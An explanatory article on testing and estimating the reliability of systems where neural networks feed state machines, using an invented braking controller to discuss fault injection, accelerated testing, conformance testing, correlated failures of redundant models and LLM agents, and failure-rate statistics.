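# Stress tests and fault injection for systems that combine neural networks with state machines

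## What these systems are and how reliability engineers test them

A combined system is a machine or program in which a neural network and a state machine together determine what it does next. Developers train the network, or neural component, on examples so that it turns images, sound or text into a label or a number. The state machine is conventional software with a finite set of named states and written rules for moving between them. Each rule has a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine makes that move. For example, a lift's control software is a state machine, and one of its guards requires the doors to be closed before the cabin moves.

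Engineers have long had methods for finding out how and how often machines break. They developed them mostly on bearings, circuit boards and computers, whose parts wear out or malfunction. A system that combines a neural network with a state machine can also go wrong when every part is intact, which limits what engineers can conclude from a test about the whole system in use.

### Three ways to join a network to written rules

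Many vehicles use machine learning for perception and conventional code for control, which is how *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes autonomous cars. The neural network's output feeds the state machine's guards, so a wrong label can allow or block a transition.

Engineers can also put the written rules in a monitor above the network. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) let learned software drive while a separate monitor, which contains no machine learning, shuts the vehicle down if an output or state falls outside a safe range. On an unmanned vehicle called APD, the monitor intervened when the vehicle went too fast. Koopman and Wagner say the learned part "usually works" and assign all the safety requirements to the monitor. This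 design depends heavily on how well engineers define "safe", and Koopman and Wagner warn that doing so takes some cleverness.

Language models are often used in a third arrangement, where an explicit workflow calls the model at certain steps. For example, a shop's refund program might have the states READ, CHECK, PAY and ASK A CLERK. At READ, a language model labels the customer's message "refund", "complaint" or "other". Ordinary code then looks up the order, and the guard on PAY requires that the order exists and the amount is below a limit. The model never issues refunds, but its label determines which rules the program applies.

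### A braking controller

An invented car of the first kind has a forward camera. For each frame, a network outputs "obstacle" or "no obstacle". A braking controller reads these outputs and is always in one of four states. In CRUISE, the car holds its speed and the controller has no obstacle on record. In TRACK, the controller has an obstacle on record and compares its distance with the car's stopping distance. (A separate range sensor measures the distance, but it cannot tell a pedestrian from a road sign, so the controller relies on the camera for that.) In BRAKE, the car brakes to a standstill. FALLBACK is a fallback mode, a simpler behaviour for when the system cannot continue normally. In this state, the car slows down and the driver takes over.

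| From | Guard | To |
|---|---|---|
| CRUISE | the network reports "obstacle" | TRACK |
| TRACK | three consecutive frames report "no obstacle" | CRUISE |
| TRACK | the obstacle is within stopping distance | BRAKE |
| BRAKE | the car stands still and the network reports "no obstacle" | CRUISE |
| any state | the camera stops delivering frames | FALLBACK |

The second row is a persistence filter, a rule that acts on a signal only after it has held for several consecutive readings. The controller has to drop obstacles eventually, or it would brake for pedestrians who had long since crossed. If it dropped one after a single "no obstacle" reading, though, it would lose a real pedestrian at every flicker in detection, so the filter waits three frames as a compromise.

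The last row covers a dead camera, but no row covers a network error when the camera is working, because a wrong "no obstacle" output looks the same as a correct one.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. The definitions here come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which refined a vocabulary that specialists had been working on since 1980. A failure is an externally visible event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

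Suppose a pedestrian stands ahead of the invented car, the controller is in TRACK, and low sun shines into the lens. The glare is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault can do harm only if a weakness already inside the system allows it. Here the weakness is in the trained weights, which produce "no obstacle" under this sort of glare, and it may have been dormant for months. The network misses the pedestrian in one frame, and the controller's count of missed frames goes from zero to one. That wrong count is an error. If the network outputs "obstacle" again in the next frame, the count returns to zero before the error can affect the car's behaviour. Engineers call this masking.

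If the glare lasts for three frames, the controller deletes the pedestrian from its record and returns to CRUISE. The system fails if this happens just as the car comes within stopping distance, because the car then brakes too late or not at all.

Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues explain that one component's failure becomes a fault for the component that depends on it. A wrong report is therefore a failure to someone studying the network alone, but an external fault to someone studying the controller. Counting how often the network misses pedestrians measures the faults that reach the controller. It doesn't show how often the car fails to brake, because the controller masks some of those faults.

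To count failures, a tester needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the observed behaviour was right. This is easy on a test track, where the tester placed the dummy pedestrian and knows that the car should have stopped. It is harder for language, because somebody has to judge what the text means. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) extends the older definition of failure to include text whose meaning is wrong. Even without language models, people can disagree about whether a system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues had already noted this, for instance when a system meets its specification but its users find the result unacceptable.

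### Three methods and their original purposes

Accelerated life testing estimates how long a product will last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, where engineers may have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. They run the components at a higher temperature, voltage or rate of use than normal, record when they fail, and use those times to estimate how long the components would last under normal conditions.

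Escobar and Meeker's simplest example is a bearing in a washing machine. At 8 loads a week, half of such bearings fail within 12 years. At 112 loads a week, half fail within about 10 months. Engineers call this fourteenfold speed-up an acceleration factor. The calculation assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they follow one another. When the stress is heat or voltage, the engineer also needs a model of the physical or chemical process that leads to failure. Escobar and Meeker caution that a curve can fit the test data very well and still give nonsense when extended to normal use.

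The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how the American military tests its equipment, finds the method most useful where one kind of failure dominates and depends on a single type of stress. For this reason, engineers usually apply it to components and rarely to whole systems. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) adds that the stress should stay within the product's specified limits so that the results apply to real use.

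Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) has a different aim from accelerated life testing, despite the similar name. In *HALT and HASS*, Hobbs (2008) writes that he coined the term in 1988 for a practice he had previously called design ruggedization. Engineers take a few units of a new design and shake, heat and chill them well beyond anything they will meet in service, until something breaks. Then they find out why it broke and change the design. Hobbs states explicitly that the stresses are not meant to imitate real conditions. He contrasts the method with the usual qualification test, in which everyone hopes the product will pass.

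HALT identifies a product's weak points but does not estimate its failure rate. According to the National Research Council, the tests are too short and the stresses too extreme to assess reliability. Escobar and Meeker point out that engineers also change the product in response to what they find, so the data describe a design that is no longer the one on sale. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* examines the practice of claiming a level of reliability in normal use because a few units all survived one very high stress. That claim depends on knowing how stress relates to the probability of failure, and the test itself does not provide that information.

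It is also unclear which failures matter. Hobbs accepts any stress, however unrealistic, as long as it exposes a failure that customers would eventually see. The National Research Council describes HALT as provoking failures that are unlikely in normal operation. Escobar and Meeker want engineers to decide case by case, by tracing each failure to its root cause, and they cite a product whose makers spent heavily to remove a failure that would never have occurred in use. A tester who shines ever stronger light into a neural network's camera will also have to decide whether the resulting failures matter.

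Fault injection tests a system's error handling by causing faults on purpose. This is necessary because error handling runs only when something goes wrong, which may be rare. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) describes injecting physical faults into a prototype computer. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) distinguishes two uses of the technique. One is to find and repair defects in the error handling. The other is to estimate how well the error handling performs, above all its coverage, which is the probability that it deals safely with a fault once the fault is present.

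Their scheme requires the experimenter to specify four things, and the braking controller can illustrate them:

- The faults. The tester overwrites the network's report with "no obstacle" for one, two, three or more frames in a row, starting at chosen moments. The full list of faults, with the place, time, size and duration of each, is the fault model.
- The workload, meaning what the system is doing meanwhile. Here a simulated car approaches a pedestrian at various speeds.
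- The readings, such as the controller's state at each frame, the brake pressure and the final distance from the pedestrian.
- The measures that the tester derives from the readings, such as the share of runs in which the car stopped in time.

Some injected faults have no effect, as when the tester writes "no obstacle" over a frame for which the network had already reported "no obstacle". Arlat and colleagues exclude such runs when they measure how the system copes with errors. If the system has not responded by the end of a run, the tester cannot know whether it would have responded a second later or never. To keep the estimate as unbiased as possible, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both faults and workloads at random from those expected in real operation.

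The terms for these methods have since come to overlap. Koopman and Wagner use "accelerated stress testing via fault injection" for a technique that feeds corrupted values and sensor data to a vehicle's software. They report a list of defects, some of which extensive field testing had missed. The technique's purpose is close to that of HALT, and "accelerated" does not imply that anyone can convert the result into a lifetime.

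### When nothing has broken

A bearing fails because every load wears it a little. Using it more often speeds up the same wear that would have occurred in a kitchen over 12 years, so engineers can use the test results to predict its life in normal use. A network with fixed weights does not wear with use. Unless its designers have added randomness, it gives the same answer to the same frame on the first day and on the thousandth. If it misses a pedestrian in strong glare, it is responding to a different input, and the miss does not mean that it would eventually have failed in clear weather. The National Research Council restricts accelerated life testing to hardware.

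As Bensalem and colleagues recount, the established safety standards for critical systems deal with hazards caused by malfunction. A newer standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the design performs too poorly in some situation or because its specification was incomplete or wrong. The hypothetical car in low sun poses this second kind of hazard, since its camera, processor and controller all work as built.

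Learned components are prone to this second sort of hazard because nobody has fully specified what they should do. Koopman and Wagner observe that the training data act as the requirements, and that a moderately rare case missing from the data may cause unexpected behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues consider very high reliability difficult but possible for conventional software, and unlikely for a learned model because failures are so easy to find.

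Duplication, a standard defence against broken hardware, is also weaker here. Avižienis and colleagues accept two identical channels as protection against physical faults, assuming that hardware components break independently. They call for channels designed separately by different people when the same input would trigger the same design fault each time. Two copies of one camera network will miss the same pedestrian if given the same frame. The three-frame rule has a similar weakness, because glare that spoils one frame will probably spoil the next.

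The other two methods transfer better. Looking for weak points under harsh conditions makes as much sense for a network as for a circuit board, provided that somebody checks whether those conditions occur on real roads. Fault injection suits the conventional half of the system well. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, even suggests injecting wrong predictions into products already in use, so that developers never rely on the model being right. Engineers can inject three false reports of "no obstacle" into the braking controller to see what the car does next, but this experiment can't show how often the sun causes three such reports.

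### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The *Safety* chapter borrows an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer even if the walls are thin.

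A more accurate camera network misses fewer pedestrians, but each remaining miss is as dangerous as before unless something else in the car catches it. Koopman and Wagner therefore put a monitor in charge of safety, so that a failure of the learned driving software becomes a "drivability" problem, an annoyance to the passengers. The chapter goes further and treats safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings, which analyzing a model alone cannot establish. Accidents can happen through unforeseen interactions even when every component meets its specification.

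The two aims can also conflict. A car that entered FALLBACK at every shadow would hit few pedestrians, but it would hardly be worth driving, and its constant slowing would be dangerous on a fast road. A refund program that sent every message to a clerk would never pay out a wrong refund by itself, but it would be useless to the shop.

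## What can be proved about the state machine and the network together

A tester can prove a good deal about a state machine without knowing anything about the network that feeds it. The invented braking controller has few states and few kinds of input, and some test methods for machines like that have a mathematical guarantee.

### Testing the controller alone

The part of the controller that keeps or drops an obstacle is small enough to test by hand. It has four states, CRUISE, TRACK-0, TRACK-1 and TRACK-2, where the number is the count of missed frames. Each frame brings one of two inputs, O for "obstacle" or N for "no obstacle". An O always leads to TRACK-0. Each N moves the controller one step along the sequence TRACK-0, TRACK-1, TRACK-2, CRUISE, and further Ns in CRUISE change nothing. After every frame, the tester can read whether the controller has an obstacle on record.

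State coverage, the easiest target, requires the tests to put the machine into every state at least once. The single run ONN, starting from CRUISE, does this. Transition coverage requires the tests to use every transition at least once. The machine has eight transitions, and the five short runs N, OO, ONO, ONNO and ONNN use them all.

Suppose a programming mistake leaves the controller in TRACK-1 after an O, when it should reset the count. The controller could then drop a pedestrian from its record after three misses that were not consecutive. It would still pass all five runs, because it has an obstacle on record after ONO whether its count is zero or one. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, calls it a transfer error when a machine gives the right response but moves to the wrong state. He showed that transition coverage finds every wrong response but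 can miss transfer errors.

Chow's remedy is now known as the W-method. (Vasilevskii found it independently.) Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the ingredients, which for the controller are:

- A state cover, a set of input sequences that together reach every state. The empty sequence, O, ON and ONN will do.
- A characterisation set, a set of sequences that tell any two states apart. Reading the record at once separates CRUISE from the others. One N then separates TRACK-2 from TRACK-0 and TRACK-1, and NN separates those two from each other.
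- A number *k*, the most extra states that the tester thinks the real controller might have.

The tester takes each sequence in the state cover, appends every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, and then appends each sequence in the characterisation set. With *k* = 0 this gives 36 combinations, but many are duplicates or the beginnings of longer ones. Five runs remain: NNN, OONN, ONONN, ONNONN and ONNNNN. The programmer's mistake shows up in ONONN, where a correct controller still has the pedestrian on record and the faulty one no longer does.

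If the controller has at most four states and passes these five runs of at most six frames each, it will handle every sequence of Os and Ns correctly, however long.

What can be proved depends on the assumption about the number of states, and every finite set of tests needs some such assumption. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that a machine could behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and fail on the next one. For example, a controller with a frame counter that overflowed after 65,536 frames would behave correctly for the first 36 minutes at 30 frames a second.

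The tester can allow for more states by raising *k*, but the number of tests then grows exponentially. One forgotten yes/no variable in the code could turn four states into eight. To cover that possibility, the tester would have to put 63 sequences in the middle of the tests instead of three. Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume that a real program has only a few extra states. They also proved that the W-method detects more than its inventors claimed. It finds any wrong machine whose states all lie within *k* inputs of a state that the state cover reaches, even if that machine has a great many states. The method would still miss the overflowing counter, because the counter's bad state is thousands of frames away.

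Chow also requires that no counter outside the listed states influence what the machine does next, so the count of missed frames had to become part of the state. Someone must also work out the correct responses from the written specification, and Chow warns that the tests cannot reveal every mistake in that specification.

For a combined system, the most important limit of these tests is that they don't check whether a network would give the guards the right inputs. The tests establish what the controller does when it receives an O or an N, but the tester supplies those letters. One of the five runs begins with ONNN, and the controller must delete the obstacle to pass it. If glare makes a network produce the same ONNN while a pedestrian is standing in the road, a controller that has passed every test will delete the obstacle even though the pedestrian is still there.

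### The persistence filter in numbers

The three-frame filter is supposed to make up for the network's mistakes. How well it does so depends on how the mistakes are spread.

Suppose the network misses a visible pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in another. The chance that it misses the pedestrian in all three of three given frames is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

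Now suppose that 1% of driving takes place in low sun, where the network misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames. Elsewhere the rate stays at 5%, and within each condition the misses are still independent. The average miss rate rises only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.0585. An engineer who knew only this average might cube it and expect three misses in a row with probability 0.0002. The correct calculation handles the two conditions separately:

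0.99 × 0.05³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0074

This is 37 times the engineer's figure. Making the filter longer hardly helps:

| Assumption | Three misses in a row | Five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 0.05 everywhere | 0.000125 | 0.0000003 |
| Average rate of 0.0585, treated as independent | 0.0002 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.05 in ordinary driving, 0.9 in low sun | 0.0074 | 0.0059 |

Low sun accounts for about 15% of the single misses in this example but 98% of the triple ones. The filter removes scattered errors very effectively and leaves the persistent ones. (Researchers who injected faults into driving software have also seen brief errors disappear before they affected the car.)

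Lowering the average miss rate can therefore do little to prevent three misses in a row. If the developers halve the miss rate in ordinary driving, the average falls from 0.0585 to about 0.034, but the chance of three misses in a row only falls from 0.0074 to 0.0073. Reducing the miss rate in low sun from 90% to 70% barely changes the average but cuts the chance of three misses in a row by about half.

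Even 0.0074 may be too low, because it is calculated as if misses in low sun were independent, and glare usually lasts longer than one frame.

A long enough filter would eventually work. Under the same assumptions, 42 frames would bring the probability back below 0.000125. At 30 frames a second that takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car might brake for a pedestrian who had already left. Some designs also filter in the other direction and act on a new obstacle only after several reports. Delay is more dangerous there, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in 1.4 seconds. (The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a one-second delay before braking for a similar purpose.)

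### Redundant channels and common causes

An engineer might add a second camera network instead of more frames, and let the controller drop an obstacle only when both networks miss it. By the same arithmetic, if both networks have the miss rates above and fail independently within each condition, they both miss a given frame with probability 0.0106. Multiplying their average miss rates would give 0.0034. When one condition, such as low sun here, causes several components to fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

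N-version programming made it important in the 1980s to know whether separately developed programs fail independently. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority's answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance that most of them fail on the same input is tiny. Engineers were already using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

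Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

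Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

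Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The design does leave room for doubt, because the programmers were students, more than half of them without a first degree, and nobody imposed a common development method. Knight and Leveson address some of these doubts in their original paper. They consider the acceptance test a realistic amount of checking for such software, and they point out that a mistake shared by all the programs and the reference program would only strengthen their conclusion, since they would have missed some joint failures. They reach a fairly modest conclusion, that designers should use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors when they calculate its reliability.

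Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

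Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires a program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages, so the apparent diversity did little to prevent it.

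Ron and colleagues tested majority voting on every group of three programs and found that the average number of failures still fell, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They take this as strong evidence for the method. But much of the gain comes from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and produced more than half of all the failures. Two sound programs easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs were wrong on the same input. Much like the persistence filter, voting removes errors that one program makes alone and keeps those that several share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, also describes correlated failure as a limit on majority voting.

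For very reliable systems, testing cannot show whether the independence assumption holds. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They also don't think the other arguments for independence are strong enough to let engineers assume it.

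### Neural models that fail together

The experiments on N-version programming concern conventional code, some of it written by a neural network, whereas in a combined system the networks produce answers while the system runs. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how often two language models fail on the same task. The tasks were short retail and financial jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and conventional code checked the results. In each main comparison, two agents handled 6,000 tasks, with the first passing its work to the second.

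When both agents ran the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%. A team that used a second copy of its model to check the first would gain very little.

Some of this could come from the first agent's mistakes spoiling the second agent's input, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested the agents working separately and found the same strong association.

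Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association significantly in every arrangement, but the practical improvement was modest. With a model from another company, both agents failed on 33.1% of the tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues had also expected a change of company to help when the models already differed, but they report that it made no reliable difference. The main experiment used fairly small models with high failure rates, so its exact percentages may not carry over to stronger ones. In a smaller run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected under independence, although here too the second agent was working from the first one's output.

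When a workflow needs both agents to succeed, it is better for their failures to fall on the same tasks. The two copies of one model both succeeded on 59.7% of the tasks, while multiplying their success rates would have predicted only 38%. Dependence is a danger when the workflow relies on the second agent as a backup or a check. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite this experiment as a reason not to multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model.

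Adding a third agent and a vote does not remove the problem. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that even agents built on different models usually share a prompt template, a source of evidence and much of their training data. The code that combines their answers can also fail. If it fails once in a thousand cases, the system will fail at least that often, however many agents vote.

We can guarantee a minimum rate at which several models all succeed without assuming independence, but the guarantee is weak unless we measure the models together. Suppose four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks. If each agent failed on a different quarter of the tasks, the four would never all succeed on the same task, so their individual rates guarantee nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues tighten the guarantee by also counting how often each pair and each trio of agents succeeds together. A program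 then finds the lowest joint success rate consistent with those counts. In their data, all four agents succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. With the pairs they could guarantee a rate of at least 24.6%, and with the trios 41.2%, both at 95% confidence. These guarantees apply only to tasks drawn from the same mix as the test, so they would no longer hold if, for example, a shop's customers sent more ambiguous messages than the test contained.

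### Proofs about networks in control loops

Statistical guarantees always depend on a sample. A network whose weights no longer change is a fixed calculation, so in principle one can prove statements about all its inputs in some range, as Zhang and Li (2019) observe in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*. A network that keeps learning in service needs checks while it runs.

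A verification program begins with a range for each input and works out which outputs are possible. For example, a single artificial neuron might calculate 2*x* − *y* and output zero if the result is negative. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must lie between 0.6 and 0.9, which is a proof about infinitely many inputs. The proof is harder when 2*x* − *y* can be either positive or negative, because the neuron then outputs zero for some inputs and 2*x* − *y* for others. The program can examine both cases separately, but 300 such neurons may produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations. It can instead accept a looser range, but that range may be too loose to prove anything useful.

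A control loop adds another difficulty because the network's output moves the car, which changes the next input. The program therefore has to carry its ranges through every step, and any looseness in them builds up.

For these reasons, the strongest proofs have been about small networks. A well-known set from 2017 covered networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The proofs covered the advice but not the resulting flight paths. Benchmark problems for complete control loops have mostly used controllers with tens or hundreds of neurons that take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed. Researchers can prove narrower statements about much larger image networks, for example that no slight change in pixel brightness alters the label of one particular picture.

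Reviews show that this research was far from practical certification a few years ago. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and concluded that no certification method existed for software with learned components. Zhang and Li examined 83 earlier papers on neural control software and found none that focused on defence against common-cause failure.

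Faster verification programs would solve only part of the problem for networks that process camera images. To prove that such a network always reports pedestrians, somebody would first have to define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian. Networks are trained for this task largely because nobody knows how to write that definition.

Engineers can prove something about the rest of the car under a stated condition. For the braking controller, the condition might be that the camera keeps delivering frames, that the network reports a pedestrian at least once before he is within stopping distance, and that it never misses him three times in a row after that. Under this condition, the controller cannot drop the pedestrian while it is in TRACK, so it will always reach BRAKE in time. The proof covers every sequence of reports that meets the condition.

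Attempting such a proof can also expose a weakness in the design. Suppose the engineer tries to prove that a stopped car will stay put while the pedestrian is in front of it. The proof fails because, when the car is standing still, a single "no obstacle" report from the network is enough to switch the controller from BRAKE to CRUISE. The condition allows the network single misses, so the car may start to move towards a pedestrian it has just stopped for. The designers forgot to give BRAKE a persistence filter like the one in TRACK.

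They can correct that rule and complete the proof, but they still have to find out how often the network meets the condition on real roads. With the miss rates assumed earlier, it would miss three given frames in a row about once in 135.

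## From stress-test results to a failure rate

An engineer can estimate the failure rate by driving the car in ordinary conditions and counting how often it fails. This needs no theory about stress, but it takes an enormous amount of driving when failures are rare.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* needs so many trials that a system which really failed with probability *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

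(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small.

To show that the refund program pays out wrongly on fewer than one message in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 test messages without a single wrong refund. If there is one wrong refund, it needs about 4,700 messages in total. The messages must also be independent and typical of what customers send. Showing a camera network with fixed weights the same clip 3,000 times counts as one trial, because the network gives the same answer every time.

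*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars killed people at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

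Koopman and Wagner did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one crash causing death or serious injury per 134 million miles in 2015. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches that rate takes 401 million miles without such a crash. Koopman and Wagner call even these distances optimistic, because they assume that test driving is representative and that crashes are random and independent.

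Aviation requirements are far stricter, and a common one allows a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, don't find this unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But nobody can test for it directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

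Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of surviving another *t*₀ hours is therefore only 50%, and the assessor would need 1,900 failure-free hours to be 95% sure of the next 100. An assessor who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must have more or less believed that figure before the test.

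Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judge that their argument still holds, because the main doubt is now about the simulator and the oracle rather than the number of trials. They also reject the idea, which some readers took from their earlier paper, that one fixed limit applies to how dependable anyone can show a system to be. A simple shutdown program for a nuclear reactor allows stronger claims than a large air traffic control system.

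Engineers disagree about what to do when a required failure rate is too low to verify by testing. Some argue that software should then be certified by how carefully its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would state the remaining doubt as a probability, even if that means nobody can have much confidence in the system before it enters service.

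### How heat shortens a hardware test

Hardware engineers avoid some of this waiting by speeding up wear. Heat accelerates many of the chemical and physical processes that ruin electronics, and a formula named after the chemist Svante Arrhenius gives the acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

Here *E*ₐ is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. The temperatures are in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. If a chip in the braking computer runs at 55 °C in use and 125 °C in the test oven, and the activation energy is 0.7 eV, then:

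(0.7/0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) ≈ 4.35, and AF ≈ 78

Each hour in the oven counts as 78 hours of use, so 1,000 hours equal almost nine years. If 100 chips all survive those 1,000 hours, they have covered the equivalent of 7.8 million hours of use. Assuming chips fail at a constant rate, the zero-failure rule then allows the engineer to claim less than one failure per 2.6 million hours. Without the heat, the same test would only support a claim of less than one failure per 33,000 hours.

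The calculation assumes that the oven causes the same kind of failure as ordinary use, and that the engineer knows both how temperature affects how quickly that failure develops and what the temperature is in use. Because the formula is exponential, small mistakes in these values can change the result substantially. If the activation energy is really 0.6 eV, the factor drops from 78 to 42. If the computer is at 65 °C behind the dashboard instead of 55 °C, the factor drops to 37.

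Even for chips, it can be hard to keep the kind of failure the same when stress is increased. Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov (2026), in *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification*, describe three ways modern chips wear out. An engineer who raises the voltage, current or temperature to study one of them may destroy the chip through another. They wrote a program to choose the stresses step by step on simulated chips. It produced enough of the intended wear without destroying the chip in 20% of its first 500 attempts and a little over half of its last 500. Because they had tuned the simulation to make the three kinds of wear compete, these percentages don't describe real laboratories, but the conflict is a real problem.

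### Fog in place of heat

All three premises of accelerated heat testing are problematic when applied to a camera network in fog. The method would estimate the network's miss rate in ordinary driving by dividing its miss rate in dense fog by an acceleration factor.

Fog, like glare, changes the network's input and does not speed up wear. The network misses pedestrians in fog because the image has little contrast, while its misses in clear weather may come from unusual clothing or from a parked van that hides half the body. A developer could therefore fix every miss in fog without preventing any of those in clear weather. In very dense fog, the pedestrian may not be visible in the image, and then a miss shows nothing about how well the developers trained the network.

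Also, no established law connects fog density to the miss rate. The tester can measure the miss rate at several densities and draw a curve, which may be fairly accurate between the measured points. Extending it to clear weather is guesswork, and retraining the network may change its shape. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress gets too high. They therefore valued stress testing for debugging but not for measuring reliability. They were writing about conventional programs. Fog is a more natural stress for a camera network than anything they had in mind, since more fog will usually mean more misses, but the tester still has no formula for calculating the clear-weather miss rate from results in fog.

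The car's conditions of use are harder to describe than the chip's, because they include weather, light, traffic and people's clothes as well as temperature. But engineers can measure them, which makes another method possible.

### Weighting the results by real use

A system's operational profile lists the conditions the system meets and each one's share of use. The tester measures the failure rate in each condition separately and weights it by that condition's share, rather than converting fog results into clear-weather results.

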